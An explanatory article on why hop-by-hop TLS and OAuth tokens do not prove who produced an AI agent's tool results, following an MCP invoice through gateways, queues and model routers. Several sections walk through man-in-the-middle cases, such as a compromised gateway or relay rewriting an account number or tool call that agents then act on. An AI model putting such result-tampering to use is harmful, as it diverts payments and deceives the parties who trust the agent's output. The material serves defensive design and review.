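# Transport Identity and Message-Level Origin Authentication for AI Agent Tool Calls

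## Tool calls, tool results and the parties that carry them

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on other systems, for instance to look up a record, search the web or send a payment. It does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function or query a service. The model writes each request, and the agent's software sends it. The tool returns data, called the tool result, and the agent's next step usually depends on it.

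A tool result often passes through several machines. Its origin is the party that produced it. An intermediary is any party that receives the result and sends it on, and a consumer is any agent, program, log or person that relies on it in the end. Each connection between two neighbouring parties is a hop.

Ordinary network security works hop by hop. Transport identity is what an authenticated connection establishes about the party at its other end. Message-level origin authentication proves who produced a message, and the proof stays with the message so that a consumer can check it after any number of hops. A system can have sound transport identity on every hop without giving consumers proof of origin.

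### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot open a network connection or query a database. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers. The software around the model does the running, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with a schema for each tool's inputs.
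2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
3. The software runs the operation itself or sends the call to a tool server, and receives the result.
4. The software sends the model a new request that contains the earlier messages, the call and the result.
5. The model writes a final answer or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

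Suppose a company's accounts agent has to process invoice 4471 from a supplier. The model writes a call to the `get_invoice` tool with the invoice number as its argument. The agent's software sends the call to the supplier's server, which returns an amount of 1,250.00 euros and a bank account number. The software then adds that data to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

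OpenAI's *function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. Each result carries a `call_id` that links it to the call it answers but doesn't identify who wrote it. The developer chooses the result's format, which can be a plain string. The model therefore has only the text that the software gives it. If someone replaces the account number with another of the same form, nothing in the context shows the change, so any check of origin has to happen in software, before the result reaches the model.

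Anthropic runs web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search on its own infrastructure and feeds the output directly to the model. The developer reads afterwards what ran and what came back, and so depends on the model provider's report. The agent's own software executes the invoice tool, and Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic works this way.

### The Model Context Protocol

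The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol for connecting agents to tools. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits in its July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

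The Model Context Protocol (2026) introduction for developers describes three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant or the accounts agent. For each server it uses, the host creates one client, a component that holds the connection. A server is any program that supplies data or functions through the protocol, whether it runs in a distant data centre or on the same laptop. Servers are not supposed to see the whole conversation or each other's data. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full history stays with the host, so results from different servers come together there.

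Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing function calls and their answers as JSON. A request names a method and its parameters and carries an `id`, and the response repeats the `id`. The invoice call looks like this when it follows the pattern in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
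  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "4471" }
  }
}
```

A real request must also carry a `_meta` block with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The supplier's server answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
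        "text": "{\"invoice_id\":\"4471\",\"amount\":\"1250.00\",\"currency\":\"EUR\",\"account\":\"DE89370400440532013000\"}"
      }
    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "invoice_id": "4471",
      "amount": "1250.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The account number appears twice in this message because a tool that returns structured data should also return the same data as text for older clients. Two programs that handle the message may therefore read the number from different places.

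Neither copy includes evidence of its origin. A result can include a `serverInfo` field with the server's name and version, but the Model Context Protocol project describes that field as an aid to debugging and compatibility. The server fills in the field itself, and any other party that can write the message can also set the name. The Model Context Protocol specification also warns that server names are not guaranteed to be unique.

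These messages travel over one of two standard transports. With stdio, the client launches the server as a local process, and the two exchange lines of text through the process's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a separate web request to a single address, and the server replies with a JSON object or a stream of events. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a message has the same meaning on either transport.

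The choice of transport affects what the host can learn about the other party. A local server has no network connection to the host, so the host has no remote identity to check. If the server fetches invoices from the supplier over the web, it is an intermediary like any other, and the host can observe only the server, not the supplier.

### Sessions, certificates, hashes, signatures and MACs

A session is a period of protected communication between two parties who have agreed on secret keys for it. MCP used to have sessions of its own, with an identifier in a header, but the July 2026 version removed them. A remote MCP connection now has only the encrypted session underneath the protocol.

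Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that the "s" in "https" refers to, creates such sessions. Under its current standard, the IETF's *RFC 9846*, which replaced RFC 8446, the server always authenticates itself and the client may do so, only the two endpoints can read the data, and nobody can change the data between them without detection.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular identity, which for a web server is normally a domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, as IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains. When a TLS session opens, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

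A hash is a short value of fixed length that a public function computes from data of any length. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same value, so matching hashes show that two pieces of data are the same. But anyone can compute a hash, so a party that alters an invoice can attach a new hash to the altered version.

A digital signature adds a secret that only one party holds. The signer uses this private key, sk, to compute a value σ = Sign(sk, m) from the message m. Anyone with the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* lists origin authentication, data integrity and non-repudiation as the services that a proper implementation provides. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on intermediaries between agents and models,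 restates the usual security requirement that an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages it chooses must still have only a negligible chance of forging one on a new message.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a similar value, t = MAC(k, m), except that the same key k both makes and checks it, so anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one. Suppose the supplier, the company's gateway and a second agent all hold k. A valid MAC shows the second agent that another holder of the key made the message, but the agent cannot tell whether that was the supplier or the gateway. A signature would identify which one made it, because a third party can trace a signature to the holder of one private key.

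### The tool path and the model path

A tool result travels from the tool server to the agent, and then from the agent to the company that runs the model.

On the tool path, the usual intermediary is a gateway, which stands between agents and tool servers and routes, filters or logs the traffic. Companies install gateways to centralize access control and audit. Snap's engineering post *MCP Gateway* describes one that fronts more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, Snap's employees and Casper, its in-house agent, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it, and automated workloads make several million more each week. Results return through the same gateway, so a fault or compromise there could affect a very large number of them.

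Snap's engineers lost the caller's identity when they connected a tool that had worked locally to a central gateway. The call failed as forbidden because the receiving service identified the caller as the tool server's service account instead of the engineer. As Snap's post explains, if service A calls B and B calls C, C can identify B but has no information about A. Snap responded with a token that travels with the call and names both the original requester and the agent. Results have the same problem in the other direction. An agent whose session ends at the gateway has authenticated only the gateway, and must rely on it to identify the server that produced the result.

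MCP's designers plainly expected such intermediaries. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), clients copy the method and the tool name into HTTP headers so that load balancers and gateways can route a request without parsing its body. On an encrypted connection, those headers are encrypted too, so a gateway that reads them has to terminate TLS. One session ends at the gateway, and the message is in plain text there before another session begins.

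The model path is easier to overlook. Many agents reach their model through a router, an intermediary that forwards prompts, tool results and model replies and lets a customer use several model providers through one account. According to Xie and colleagues, the router ends the agent's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds every tool input and output in plain text for the length of the request. The agent cannot tell whether the router passed on the provider's exact reply or a substitute. The most widely deployed open-source router template alone has tens of thousands of installations. In the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request repeats the earlier messages, so the invoice passes through the router again on every later turn.

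How much this matters for the account number depends on whether the agent's software or its model supplies the number to the next system. The software holds the result as it arrived on the tool path, while the model works from a copy sent over the model path. If the software forwards its own copy, the router cannot affect the number in it. If the model writes the payment instruction, the number passes through the router on the way to the provider and again on the way back, and the model may also miscopy it. Two agents with the same gateway, tools and router can differ on this point, and a diagram of the network connections will not show the difference.

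### Invoice 4471

The accounts agent does not pay invoices. It hands them to a payments agent through a message queue, a program that stores messages until the recipient collects them. At the supplier's end, a load balancer stands in front of the invoice server and spreads incoming requests over several machines. The whole route looks like this:

```text
invoice server → supplier's load balancer → company's gateway
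    → accounts agent → message queue → payments agent

accounts agent ⇄ router ⇄ model provider
```

The top route has five hops. Even if TLS protects all five with valid certificates, the payments agent's session ends at the queue and the accounts agent's session ends at the company's gateway. Neither agent has ever had a connection to the supplier. But the payments agent sends 1,250.00 euros to DE89370400440532013000, and if that number is wrong, the money goes to somebody else.

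Many systems do not address this problem. The NSA lists "implicit trust relationships", in which one agent assumes that another's output is valid without verifying it, among the risks of MCP systems. The payments agent accepts the account number because it came from the accounts agent, which accepted it because it came through the gateway. Each may be right to trust its neighbour to report honestly what it received, but that does not establish that the supplier provided the account number.

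## What an authenticated session proves about who sent a result

Suppose for now that the company has no gateway and the accounts agent connects directly to the supplier's server at `invoices.supplier.example`. The two machines carry out the TLS handshake before the agent's software sends its tool call. Any cryptographic evidence the agent has about who sent invoice 4471 comes from that handshake and the keys it produces.

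### The handshake

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, describes the current standard, RFC 9846, as a minor, backward-compatible update that keeps the version number, so software written for the previous edition still works with it. A first connection usually goes like this:

1. The client sends a random number, a list of the algorithms it supports and its half of a key exchange. In the Diffie–Hellman form of the exchange, it picks a secret `x` and sends `g^x`.
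2. The server replies with a random number and its own half, `g^y`. Both sides can now compute `g^xy` and derive keys from it, while an eavesdropper cannot. The client now shares keys with somebody but doesn't yet know with whom.
3. The server sends its certificate. Anyone who connects to the server can get a copy, so the certificate alone doesn't show who sent it.
4. The server signs a hash of the handshake so far with the private key that matches the certificate. The client checks the signature with the public key.
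5. The server sends a MAC over the handshake, including the signature. It makes the MAC with a key derived from the exchange, which ties the identity in the certificate to the shared keys. The client checks the MAC and replies with its own.

The signature in step 4 covers exactly this:

```text
Sign(sk_server,
     64 space characters
  || "TLS 1.3, server CertificateVerify"
  || one zero byte
  || Hash(handshake messages up to and including the certificate))
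```

The hash includes the connection's new random numbers and both halves of the key exchange, so a signature from one connection will not verify in another. The hash does not include the invoice, because the server signs before the agent has requested anything, and the server signs nothing more when it responds.

The invoice gets its protection from the record keys. Each side derives one key for data from the server and another for data from the client. The server divides its answer into records and protects each one with authenticated encryption (AEAD), which encrypts the data and adds an integrity check in one operation:

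```text
record = AEAD-Encrypt(server_write_key, nonce, header, plaintext)
```

The nonce combines a secret value for the connection with a counter that goes up by one for each record. The agent's software keeps the same count. If anyone changes, repeats or reorders a record, decryption fails and the software must close the connection.

### The exact claim

When all these checks succeed, the agent can conclude the following:

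> These bytes came, unaltered, from whoever controls the private key for this name, in this session.

The party that controls the key may not be the program that wrote the invoice. The supplier may have put the key on its load balancer or given it to a hosting company, and anyone who stole a copy would also pass the check.

The client can rely on the server's name only if it checks the certificate properly. The TLS standard lets the designers of each application decide how to interpret certificates. The agent's software has to confirm that the certificate chains to a trusted certificate authority and that the name in it is the one the agent meant to reach. Rescorla warns that a client is open to a man-in-the-middle attack if it takes the public key from a certificate without validating the certificate. If a developer turns off certificate checks to get past an error during testing, the connection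 is still encrypted, but anyone could be at the other end.

TLS guarantees that the records that arrived are unaltered, but not that all of them arrived. Each side is supposed to send a closing message, `close_notify`, when it has finished sending. If the connection closes without one, the receiver cannot tell from TLS whether it has the whole answer, and a list of invoices might be missing its last entries.

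A session may also depend on an older one, because a client can save time by resuming an earlier connection with a key the two sides agreed on then. The server sends no certificate and signs nothing when this happens, and its identity carries over from the original handshake. A client may use a resumption ticket for at most seven days, but the server can keep issuing new ones, so a chain of resumed sessions could in principle continue indefinitely. Rescorla recommends limiting the chain's total length based on the certificate's lifetime, the chance that its issuer has revoked it and the time since the server last signed. An investigator tracing a wrong account number may therefore find that the supplier's name in the connection log depends on a signature made days or weeks before the invoice.

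### What mutual TLS adds

In the handshake above, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the server also requests a certificate from the client, which sends one along with its own signature over the handshake. The supplier then knows which customer's agent is asking for the invoice, but the agent learns nothing new about the invoice.

Mutual TLS matters more where the result travels from client to server. The accounts agent opens the connection to the message queue and uploads the invoice, so the sender of the result is the TLS client. Ordinary TLS would authenticate the queue to the agent but give the queue no evidence of who uploaded the data. A reviewer therefore needs to know which side opened each connection as well as whether it uses TLS.

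Depending on its settings, a server that requests a certificate and receives none may end the handshake, or it may continue and treat the client as unauthenticated. The client can't tell from TLS whether the server treats it as authenticated. A team that relies on mutual TLS should therefore confirm that its servers refuse clients without certificates.

IETF's *Exported Authenticators in TLS*, a TLS extension, lets either side prove further identities after the handshake. These proofs can travel outside the connection, and they authenticate one party to the other. They do not authenticate results, because they do not sign the data the parties exchange.

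### Tokens identify the caller

MCP's access rules build on OAuth, a widely used framework for controlling access with tokens. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), support for these rules is optional. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorization server issues the token, the client presents it, and the MCP server validates it. The client attaches the token to every HTTP request, and the MCP server must check that the token was issued specifically for that server.

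None of this authenticates the response, which carries no token. Even if a server accepts the agent's token, that doesn't prove who sent the response, because an impostor could ignore the token and return its own invoice. If the authorization server states its identity when it responds, the client must compare that identity with the one it recorded earlier. This check concerns the token's issuer and doesn't show who wrote the invoice.

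MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Sender-constrained tokens fix this by making a stolen token useless without the client's private key. With DPoP, an IETF standard, the client uses that key to sign a short proof covering each request's HTTP method and address. Another IETF standard ties the token to the client's certificate in mutual TLS. Both let the supplier be more confident about who is calling, but the agent still depends on the TLS session to know who answered.

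An MCP server must accept only tokens valid for its own resources and must not pass on any others. A gateway that acts as an MCP server towards the agent therefore needs a separate token for the supplier. Unless that token also names the agent, as Snap's does, the supplier can identify only the gateway.

The upload to the queue is different because the caller also sends the result. A token on that hop identifies the sender, but only to the queue.

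### Local servers have no certificate

With the stdio transport, the client launches the server itself, so there is no handshake or certificate. The OAuth rules do not apply, and the server takes any credentials it needs from its environment, such as variables set at launch.

The host can still attribute the bytes it reads to the output of the process that it started with a particular command. This attribution relies on the operating system rather than cryptography, and its value depends on the program file. If any user of the machine can replace that file, the attribution establishes little more than the file's name.

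Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so one conversation may contain results from two runs of the program, or from two versions if somebody installed an update in between. A host that logs the program file's hash at each launch can later tell the versions apart.

The Model Context Protocol specification notes that the same line-by-line message format also works over a plain TCP connection. A team that uses this to move a local server to another machine can keep its message-handling code. But the host can no longer identify the server as a process it launched, and unless the team adds TLS, it has no certificate to check instead.

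### MCP without sessions

Before the July 28, 2026 revision, an MCP client and server began by exchanging `initialize` messages. A remote server could then assign a session identifier, which the client repeated in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, any request can now go to any server instance behind a load balancer, and the instances need no shared storage.

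Any party with access to the plain text could copy the old identifier, so it never proved who sent a result. The NSA warned in May 2026 that whoever hijacked a session could impersonate the client. But the identifier did group calls, so an investigator could use a log to link forty results to one opening exchange. Now the investigator has to link each result to the TLS connection that delivered it, and two consecutive results may come from different machines.

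The `serverInfo` field does not prove who sent a result, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation advises clients not to rely on it for security decisions.

A server that needs to link one call to the next can issue a handle, a value that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle does not authenticate the calls, because it travels inside the messages and through the model's context, where intermediaries on either path can read it.

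If a response breaks off, the client has to send the call again under a new `id`, so a log may contain two requests for invoice 4471 and one complete answer. A single deployment may also produce records with and without session identifiers, because older servers remain in use and a client that supports both versions of the protocol falls back to the `initialize` exchange when it connects to one.

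### Why the receiver cannot pass the proof on

The accounts agent has the invoice, received directly from the supplier, and wants to convince the payments agent that the account number is genuine. Suppose it saved the whole session, including the certificate, handshake, encrypted records and keys. The payments agent can verify the certificate and the signature, which show that someone with the supplier's private key took part in this handshake. It can also decrypt the records and read the account number, DE89370400440532013000.

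But the accounts agent has the server's record key too. It needs that key to decrypt the answer, and the same key encrypts. For any other text m′, the agent can compute

```text
record′ = AEAD-Encrypt(server_write_key, nonce, header′, m′)
```

and put the new record in the transcript in place of the original, with the header adjusted to the new length. The altered transcript passes every check that the genuine one passes. The supplier's signature still verifies because it never covered the records. So the transcript is worth no more to the payments agent than the accounts agent's word.

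When the invoice arrived, the accounts agent could be sure that the server had written the record, because only the two of them held the key and the agent had not written it. Nobody else can draw this conclusion, because they don't know whether the agent wrote the record itself.

The same holds for MACs in general, because any holder of the key could have produced the MAC, and each holder can rule out only itself. If two parties hold the key, the receiver can conclude that the other one produced the MAC, but a third party can't tell which of them did. A signature identifies the signer to third parties as well, because only the signer holds the private key.

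Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Signed but Not Safe*, in experiments on agents that pass a user's requirements to one another. Trusted software around the agents protected each list of requirements with a single MAC key, and only that software made or checked the MACs. The researchers note that such a key cannot distinguish one agent from another and that they could not give it to an outside verifier.

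They later replaced the MACs on 832 stored lists with digital signatures, using a separate key pair for each run's coordinating agent, and repeated the checks. All 832 verdicts stayed the same, with 654 lists accepted and 178 rejected, so the MACs had been just as good at detecting changes by a party without the key. The researchers also made 600 signatures with the wrong agent's key, a test that a single shared key does not allow, and all of them failed verification.

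Chen and colleagues treat signatures as a complement to mutual TLS, which ends at each hop. They did not test mutual TLS, because their experiment ran in one process without a network.

### TLS notarisation

The accounts agent could forge a record because it had the whole record key. TLS notarisation withholds part of that key from the receiver until the receiver has committed to the data it received. Two well-known designs are TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a research protocol published in 2020. Both add a verifier that takes part in the connection on the client's side. The supplier's server handles the connection as ordinary TLS and needs no changes.

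The two designs differ in detail, but in outline they work as follows:

1. The agent and the verifier act together as the client in the handshake. Each obtains one share of the key that authenticates the server's records, for example k = k_A + k_V, and neither knows k.
2. They produce the protected request through secure two-party computation, a technique that lets two parties compute a result from secret inputs without revealing those inputs to each other.
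3. The agent commits to the encrypted records it received, for instance by sending them to the verifier.
4. The verifier releases what the agent needs to check the answer. The agent may now be able to forge a record, but it can no longer change the ones it committed to.
5. The agent reveals all or part of the answer. It can also give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the answer is true without revealing the rest.

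With a zero-knowledge proof, the accounts agent could show that the invoice is for less than 2,000 euros without disclosing the bank account.

If the payments agent acts as the verifier, it gets the evidence directly, but it has to be online while the accounts agent fetches the invoice. Otherwise, a separate notary can act as the verifier and sign a statement of what it verified. The payments agent then has to trust that the notary did not collude with the accounts agent. If one company runs both agents and the notary, the notary may add little.

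Two-party computation takes far more processing and network traffic than ordinary TLS, and both grow with the amount of data. The parties also have to set it up before the connection opens, so nobody can notarise an invoice that the agent has already fetched over ordinary TLS. The proof applies only to whoever is at the other end of the TLS session. If the company's gateway terminates that session, the accounts agent can prove only what the gateway sent. To prove what the supplier sent, the gateway would have to run the protocol on its own connection to the supplier.

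A supplier willing to sign its invoices can give the payments agent better evidence than notarisation can, with much less overhead. Notarisation makes most sense when the origin will not change its server and the result is valuable enough to justify the extra party.

### When the session is enough

An authenticated session is enough proof of origin when an agent connects directly to the origin and is the only one to use the result, which it does immediately. Suppose the accounts agent asks a bank's own server for today's exchange rate and converts an amount with it right away. A signature on the rate would add little, because only the agent uses the rate and it can rely on the session.

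A connection through a load balancer can still count as direct if the agent only needs to know that the bank sent the rate, because the bank decides who holds its key. The session can't establish which program inside the bank produced the number.

If the agent saves the rate and reads it again next week, the original session is no longer enough to show where the rate came from, because anyone who could write to the agent's storage in the meantime could have changed it. The session is also not enough if somebody disputes the result. Suppose the accounts agent fetched invoice 4471 directly and paid it, and the supplier later denies having sent that account number. The company's session records may help its own staff find out what happened, but they will not prove its case to the supplier or a court, because the company had the keys it would need to fabricate them.

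## Tracing a result's path and finding the man-in-the-middle positions

With the gateway back in place, invoice 4471 crosses five hops on its way to the payments agent, and each TLS session covers only one of them. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), a proposed internet standard, describes two arrangements in which TLS cannot guarantee end-to-end authenticity. In one, a gateway terminates TLS in front of the application, and in the other, the client is behind an appliance that inspects TLS traffic. Both can occur on the same path, and the agent's code may look the same with or without them.

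A man-in-the-middle position is a place on the path where a party can read or change messages, whether or not anyone authorised that party to be there. To find these positions, a reviewer has to follow one result back from its consumer to the program that first wrote it.

### The four steps of a trace

Each consumer has its own path, so the trace begins with the consumer whose decision matters. The payments agent's path is two hops longer than the accounts agent's.

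1. List every hop. For each one, record which side opened the connection, the address in that side's settings and the name that the other side proved.
2. Mark where TLS terminates. The session ends at the machine that holds its keys, which may be some way in front of the program that produces the answer.
3. Name who holds the plain text at that point. This includes the company that runs the machine, its administrators, any plug-ins that process messages and anyone who can write to its storage.
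4. Record who could change the result there and who would notice. Somebody can notice a change only by comparing the result with a copy that did not pass through the same place.

A network diagram may not show where TLS terminates, because the same machine can act as a proxy, a gateway or a tunnel, depending on the request. The standard *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) describes these as the three main kinds of intermediary. The client chooses a proxy, usually through its settings. A gateway appears to the client as the destination server and forwards requests to servers behind it. A tunnel relays data between two connections without changing it.

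Suppose the accounts agent's settings name a company proxy. The proxy may only tunnel the agent's TLS session to the far end, in which case it handles just encrypted records, or it may terminate TLS and have the invoice in plain text. The settings can be identical either way, but the certificate differs, so the reviewer should check which authority issued the certificate the agent received. A public authority suggests a tunnel, while the company's own authority suggests an inspecting proxy. The reviewer can also fetch the certificate from outside the company's network and compare the two. A different issuer needs an explanation, but a different key is weak evidence of interception because a large site may use several certificates at once.

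The `Via` and `Forwarded` header fields can also help, since Backman and colleagues list them among the things that an intermediary may add to a message. Finding either field suggests that the message passed through an intermediary, but a message without them may have passed through one too, because anyone who holds the plain text can remove them.

The trace should cover one particular result at a known time. Fielding notes that load balancing can send later requests along a different chain of connections, and that an intermediary with a stored copy can answer without contacting the servers behind it. An investigator who uses today's route to trace last month's invoice may therefore list the wrong machines.

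### Who can hold the plain text

TLS limits an outsider on the network, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi access point, to delaying or dropping encrypted records. An outsider therefore belongs in the trace only where a hop has no TLS or the client has turned off certificate checks.

A TLS-inspecting proxy usually belongs to the company whose staff or agents are behind it. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026) describes what happens when OpenAI's coding agent connects to OpenAI through one. The proxy intercepts the handshake, presents its own certificate, signed by the company's root authority, and opens a separate TLS session to the real server. The agent accepts the certificate if someone has configured it to trust that authority. On the invoice path, the certificate would contain the supplier's name, and the proxy would hold the matching private key. A valid session would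 still show that the bytes came from whoever controls the key for that name, but that would be the company's proxy.

Users may not know that such a proxy is there. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, trusts the operating system's certificate store by default as well as its own bundled list. An inspecting proxy therefore needs no further configuration once an administrator has installed its root certificate in the system's store. Other agents fail at first. According to Craft's documentation for its agent application, the symptoms are that connections to MCP servers fail on the company network but work on a personal one, while the application's browser pane works because it uses the system's certificates. That error may be the user's only sign that somebody else terminates the session, and it disappears once the user adds the company's certificate.

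The supplier authorizes load balancers and content delivery networks to hold the plain text. A content delivery network is a group of servers, often run by another company, that keep copies of a site's content and answer requests on its behalf. Fielding's standard leaves it to the site's owner to ensure that any service with control of its private key is equally responsible. The standard defines the "origin" of a web address as its scheme, host and port, which here are `https`, `invoices.supplier.example` and `443`. An answer can therefore come from that origin without involving the invoice server. If the supplier corrected its account number this morning, a stored copy may still contain the old one.

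With an MCP gateway or a model router, the certificate contains the intermediary's own name. The agent's log correctly records a session with `mcp-gateway.company.example`, but a reviewer would be wrong to read this as a session with the supplier. Xie and colleagues point out that a client can switch model providers by changing only the endpoint address, so editing that one setting is enough to put a router on the path.

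Queues, caches, logs and memory stores keep the plain text for longer. TLS protects the invoice on its way into and out of the message queue, but not while the queue holds it, which may be overnight. Disk encryption protects against a stolen disk, but anyone with permission to write to the queue can still replace a message. The same applies to an agent's memory store.

An agent that relays a result is harder to assess than any of these, because its job may include changing the result. The accounts agent might convert a currency, merge two invoices or summarise a long one. The payments agent receives JSON containing an account number and cannot tell whether software copied the number or a model wrote it. Thomson (2022), in *Principles for the Involvement of Intermediaries in Internet Protocols*, a draft that expired in 2023, observes that an intermediary at one layer is often an endpoint at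 a lower one. The accounts agent is an endpoint of two TLS sessions and an intermediary for the invoice, so a reviewer who looks only at the network connections will miss its role as an intermediary.

### Attackers and configured endpoints

Security engineers often use "man in the middle" for an attacker who has broken into a connection, for example by defeating its encryption, forging a certificate or hijacking network routes. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares that attacker with a relay on the model path. The relay has the same messages in plain text without breaking in, because the user entered its address in the agent's settings.

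This arrangement is common. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. A custom endpoint would make sense for 25 of them, which are interactive agents and similar programs, and 23 of those accept one or let users supply their own credentials.

The user who configures a relay agrees to let it read the traffic, which it must do to route requests, but nobody agrees to let it change what the agent will execute. TLS cannot let a relay read traffic while preventing it from making changes, because a party that terminates a session has the keys to read what arrives and can then write anything into the next session. Luo and colleagues describe a model's response as r = (x, c), where x is the text for the user and c is the part that the agent executes, such as a tool call. With a direct connection, the session shows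 that c came from the model's provider, but a relay removes that assurance.

A tool result that passes through a gateway has the same weakness. The accounts agent's company authorised the gateway to route and log invoices, but the gateway can also rewrite them.

To guard against an outsider, the reviewer mostly needs to confirm that every client validates certificates. A configured endpoint passes those checks by design, so the reviewer has to ask who runs it, who else can log in to it and what they would gain from a changed result. The answers can also go out of date. Anyone who takes over a gateway gains its access to the plain text, and the agents connected to it see the same certificate as before.

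Luo and colleagues conclude that the gap exists even when every relay behaves properly, and that closing it requires a new protocol rather than stricter vetting of relays. Vetting still helps because researchers have found routers that change responses, and a careful customer can avoid some of them. But a consumer further along the path cannot verify the result of someone else's vetting.

Under Thomson's draft, protocol designers should make participants known to one another and treat any unwanted participant as an attack. By that standard, an inspecting proxy is a participant to the company that documented it but an intruder to a supplier that believes it is talking directly to the gateway. Where an intermediary must see the content, Thomson recommends integrity protection so the receiver can still authenticate the data's origin.

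### The invoice, one hop at a time

Suppose that TLS protects all five hops, every client validates certificates, and the queue requires a client certificate from anyone who uploads a message. The trace then looks like this:

| Hop | Name authenticated | Who could alter the account number after this hop | What the payments agent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice server to load balancer | `inv-07.supplier.internal`, to the load balancer | The load balancer and its administrators | Nothing, since it has no evidence of this session |
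| 2. Load balancer to gateway | `invoices.supplier.example`, to the gateway | The gateway, its plug-ins and its administrators | Nothing, unless it relies on the gateway's report |
| 3. Gateway to accounts agent | `mcp-gateway.company.example`, to the accounts agent | The agent's software, and the model, router and provider if the model writes the message | Nothing, unless it relies on the accounts agent's report |
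| 4. Accounts agent to queue | `accounts-agent`, to the queue | The queue, its administrators and anyone who can write to its storage | That the accounts agent uploaded a message, if the queue records the sender and reports it truthfully |
| 5. Queue to payments agent | `queue.company.example`, to the payments agent | The payments agent's own software | That the queue sent exactly these bytes |

The supplier's name appears once in the authenticated names, on hop 2, and the party that checked it was the gateway.

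If the company also inspects its outgoing traffic, hop 2 becomes two hops. The supplier's load balancer presents its certificate to the inspecting proxy, and the proxy presents the gateway with a certificate for the same name, issued by the company's own certificate authority. The gateway's log would still contain `invoices.supplier.example`, so the extra man-in-the-middle position appears in the trace only if somebody recorded the certificate's issuer.

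Now suppose somebody has taken over the gateway, and it replaces DE89370400440532013000 with another account number before answering the accounts agent. The supplier's load balancer sends the right number and the gateway receives it intact, but the gateway then sends the wrong number over a properly authenticated session. Each later party receives exactly what the previous one sent. All five sessions are sound, with valid certificates and records that decrypt, yet the payments agent sends 1,250.00 euros to the wrong account.

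Neither agent would notice the change, because neither has a second copy of the number to compare. The supplier will notice, perhaps weeks later, that nobody has paid the invoice. An investigator can then look for the first place where the recorded number changes. If the load balancer's log has the genuine number and the accounts agent's log has the false one, the change happened between them, and the gateway is the only party there. This works only if both sides logged the content, the supplier is willing to share its records, and nobody has edited either log.

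### Why authenticated hops do not add up

Let mᵢ be the account number that the sender on hop i sent, and rᵢ the number that the receiver got. TLS guarantees five equalities, one for each hop:

```text
r₁ = m₁    r₂ = m₂    r₃ = m₃    r₄ = m₄    r₅ = m₅
```

The payments agent needs to know that r₅ = m₁, meaning that the number it received is the one the invoice server sent. For this, each intermediary must also have forwarded the number it received:

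```text
m₂ = r₁   (load balancer)
m₃ = r₂   (gateway)
m₄ = r₃   (accounts agent)
m₅ = r₄   (queue)
```

No TLS session covers these four equalities, and the compromised gateway broke the second. A path with n hops has n conditions that TLS can guarantee and n − 1 that it cannot, so adding TLS to another hop never removes any of those n − 1. The payments agent is worse off than this count suggests, because it checked only the last session itself and relies on other parties for the other eight conditions.

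Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described the general problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, before TLS existed. They argued that a communication system cannot completely provide certain functions on its own, because only the applications at the two ends have the knowledge to do so correctly. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. They list five kinds of threat, including disk faults, software mistakes, memory errors and crashes, and a perfectly reliable network removes only one of them. The application therefore still has to compare checksums of the original and the copy, and a more reliable network only reduces how often it has to retry.

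"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also reports a case from M.I.T., where a network joined several local networks through gateways and used a checksum on every hop. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The checksums could not catch these swaps, which happened between one hop's check and the next. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed listings.

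The faulty gateway made random errors, which a checksum from the sender would have caught. Detecting deliberate changes requires a value that the gateway cannot produce, such as the supplier's signature on the invoice. Saltzer and colleagues point out that even if the network encrypts the data, it is exposed once it reaches the destination machine, and the application must still check the message's authenticity.

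TLS is still useful because it narrows the possible culprits from everyone who carries the traffic to the parties in the table's third column.

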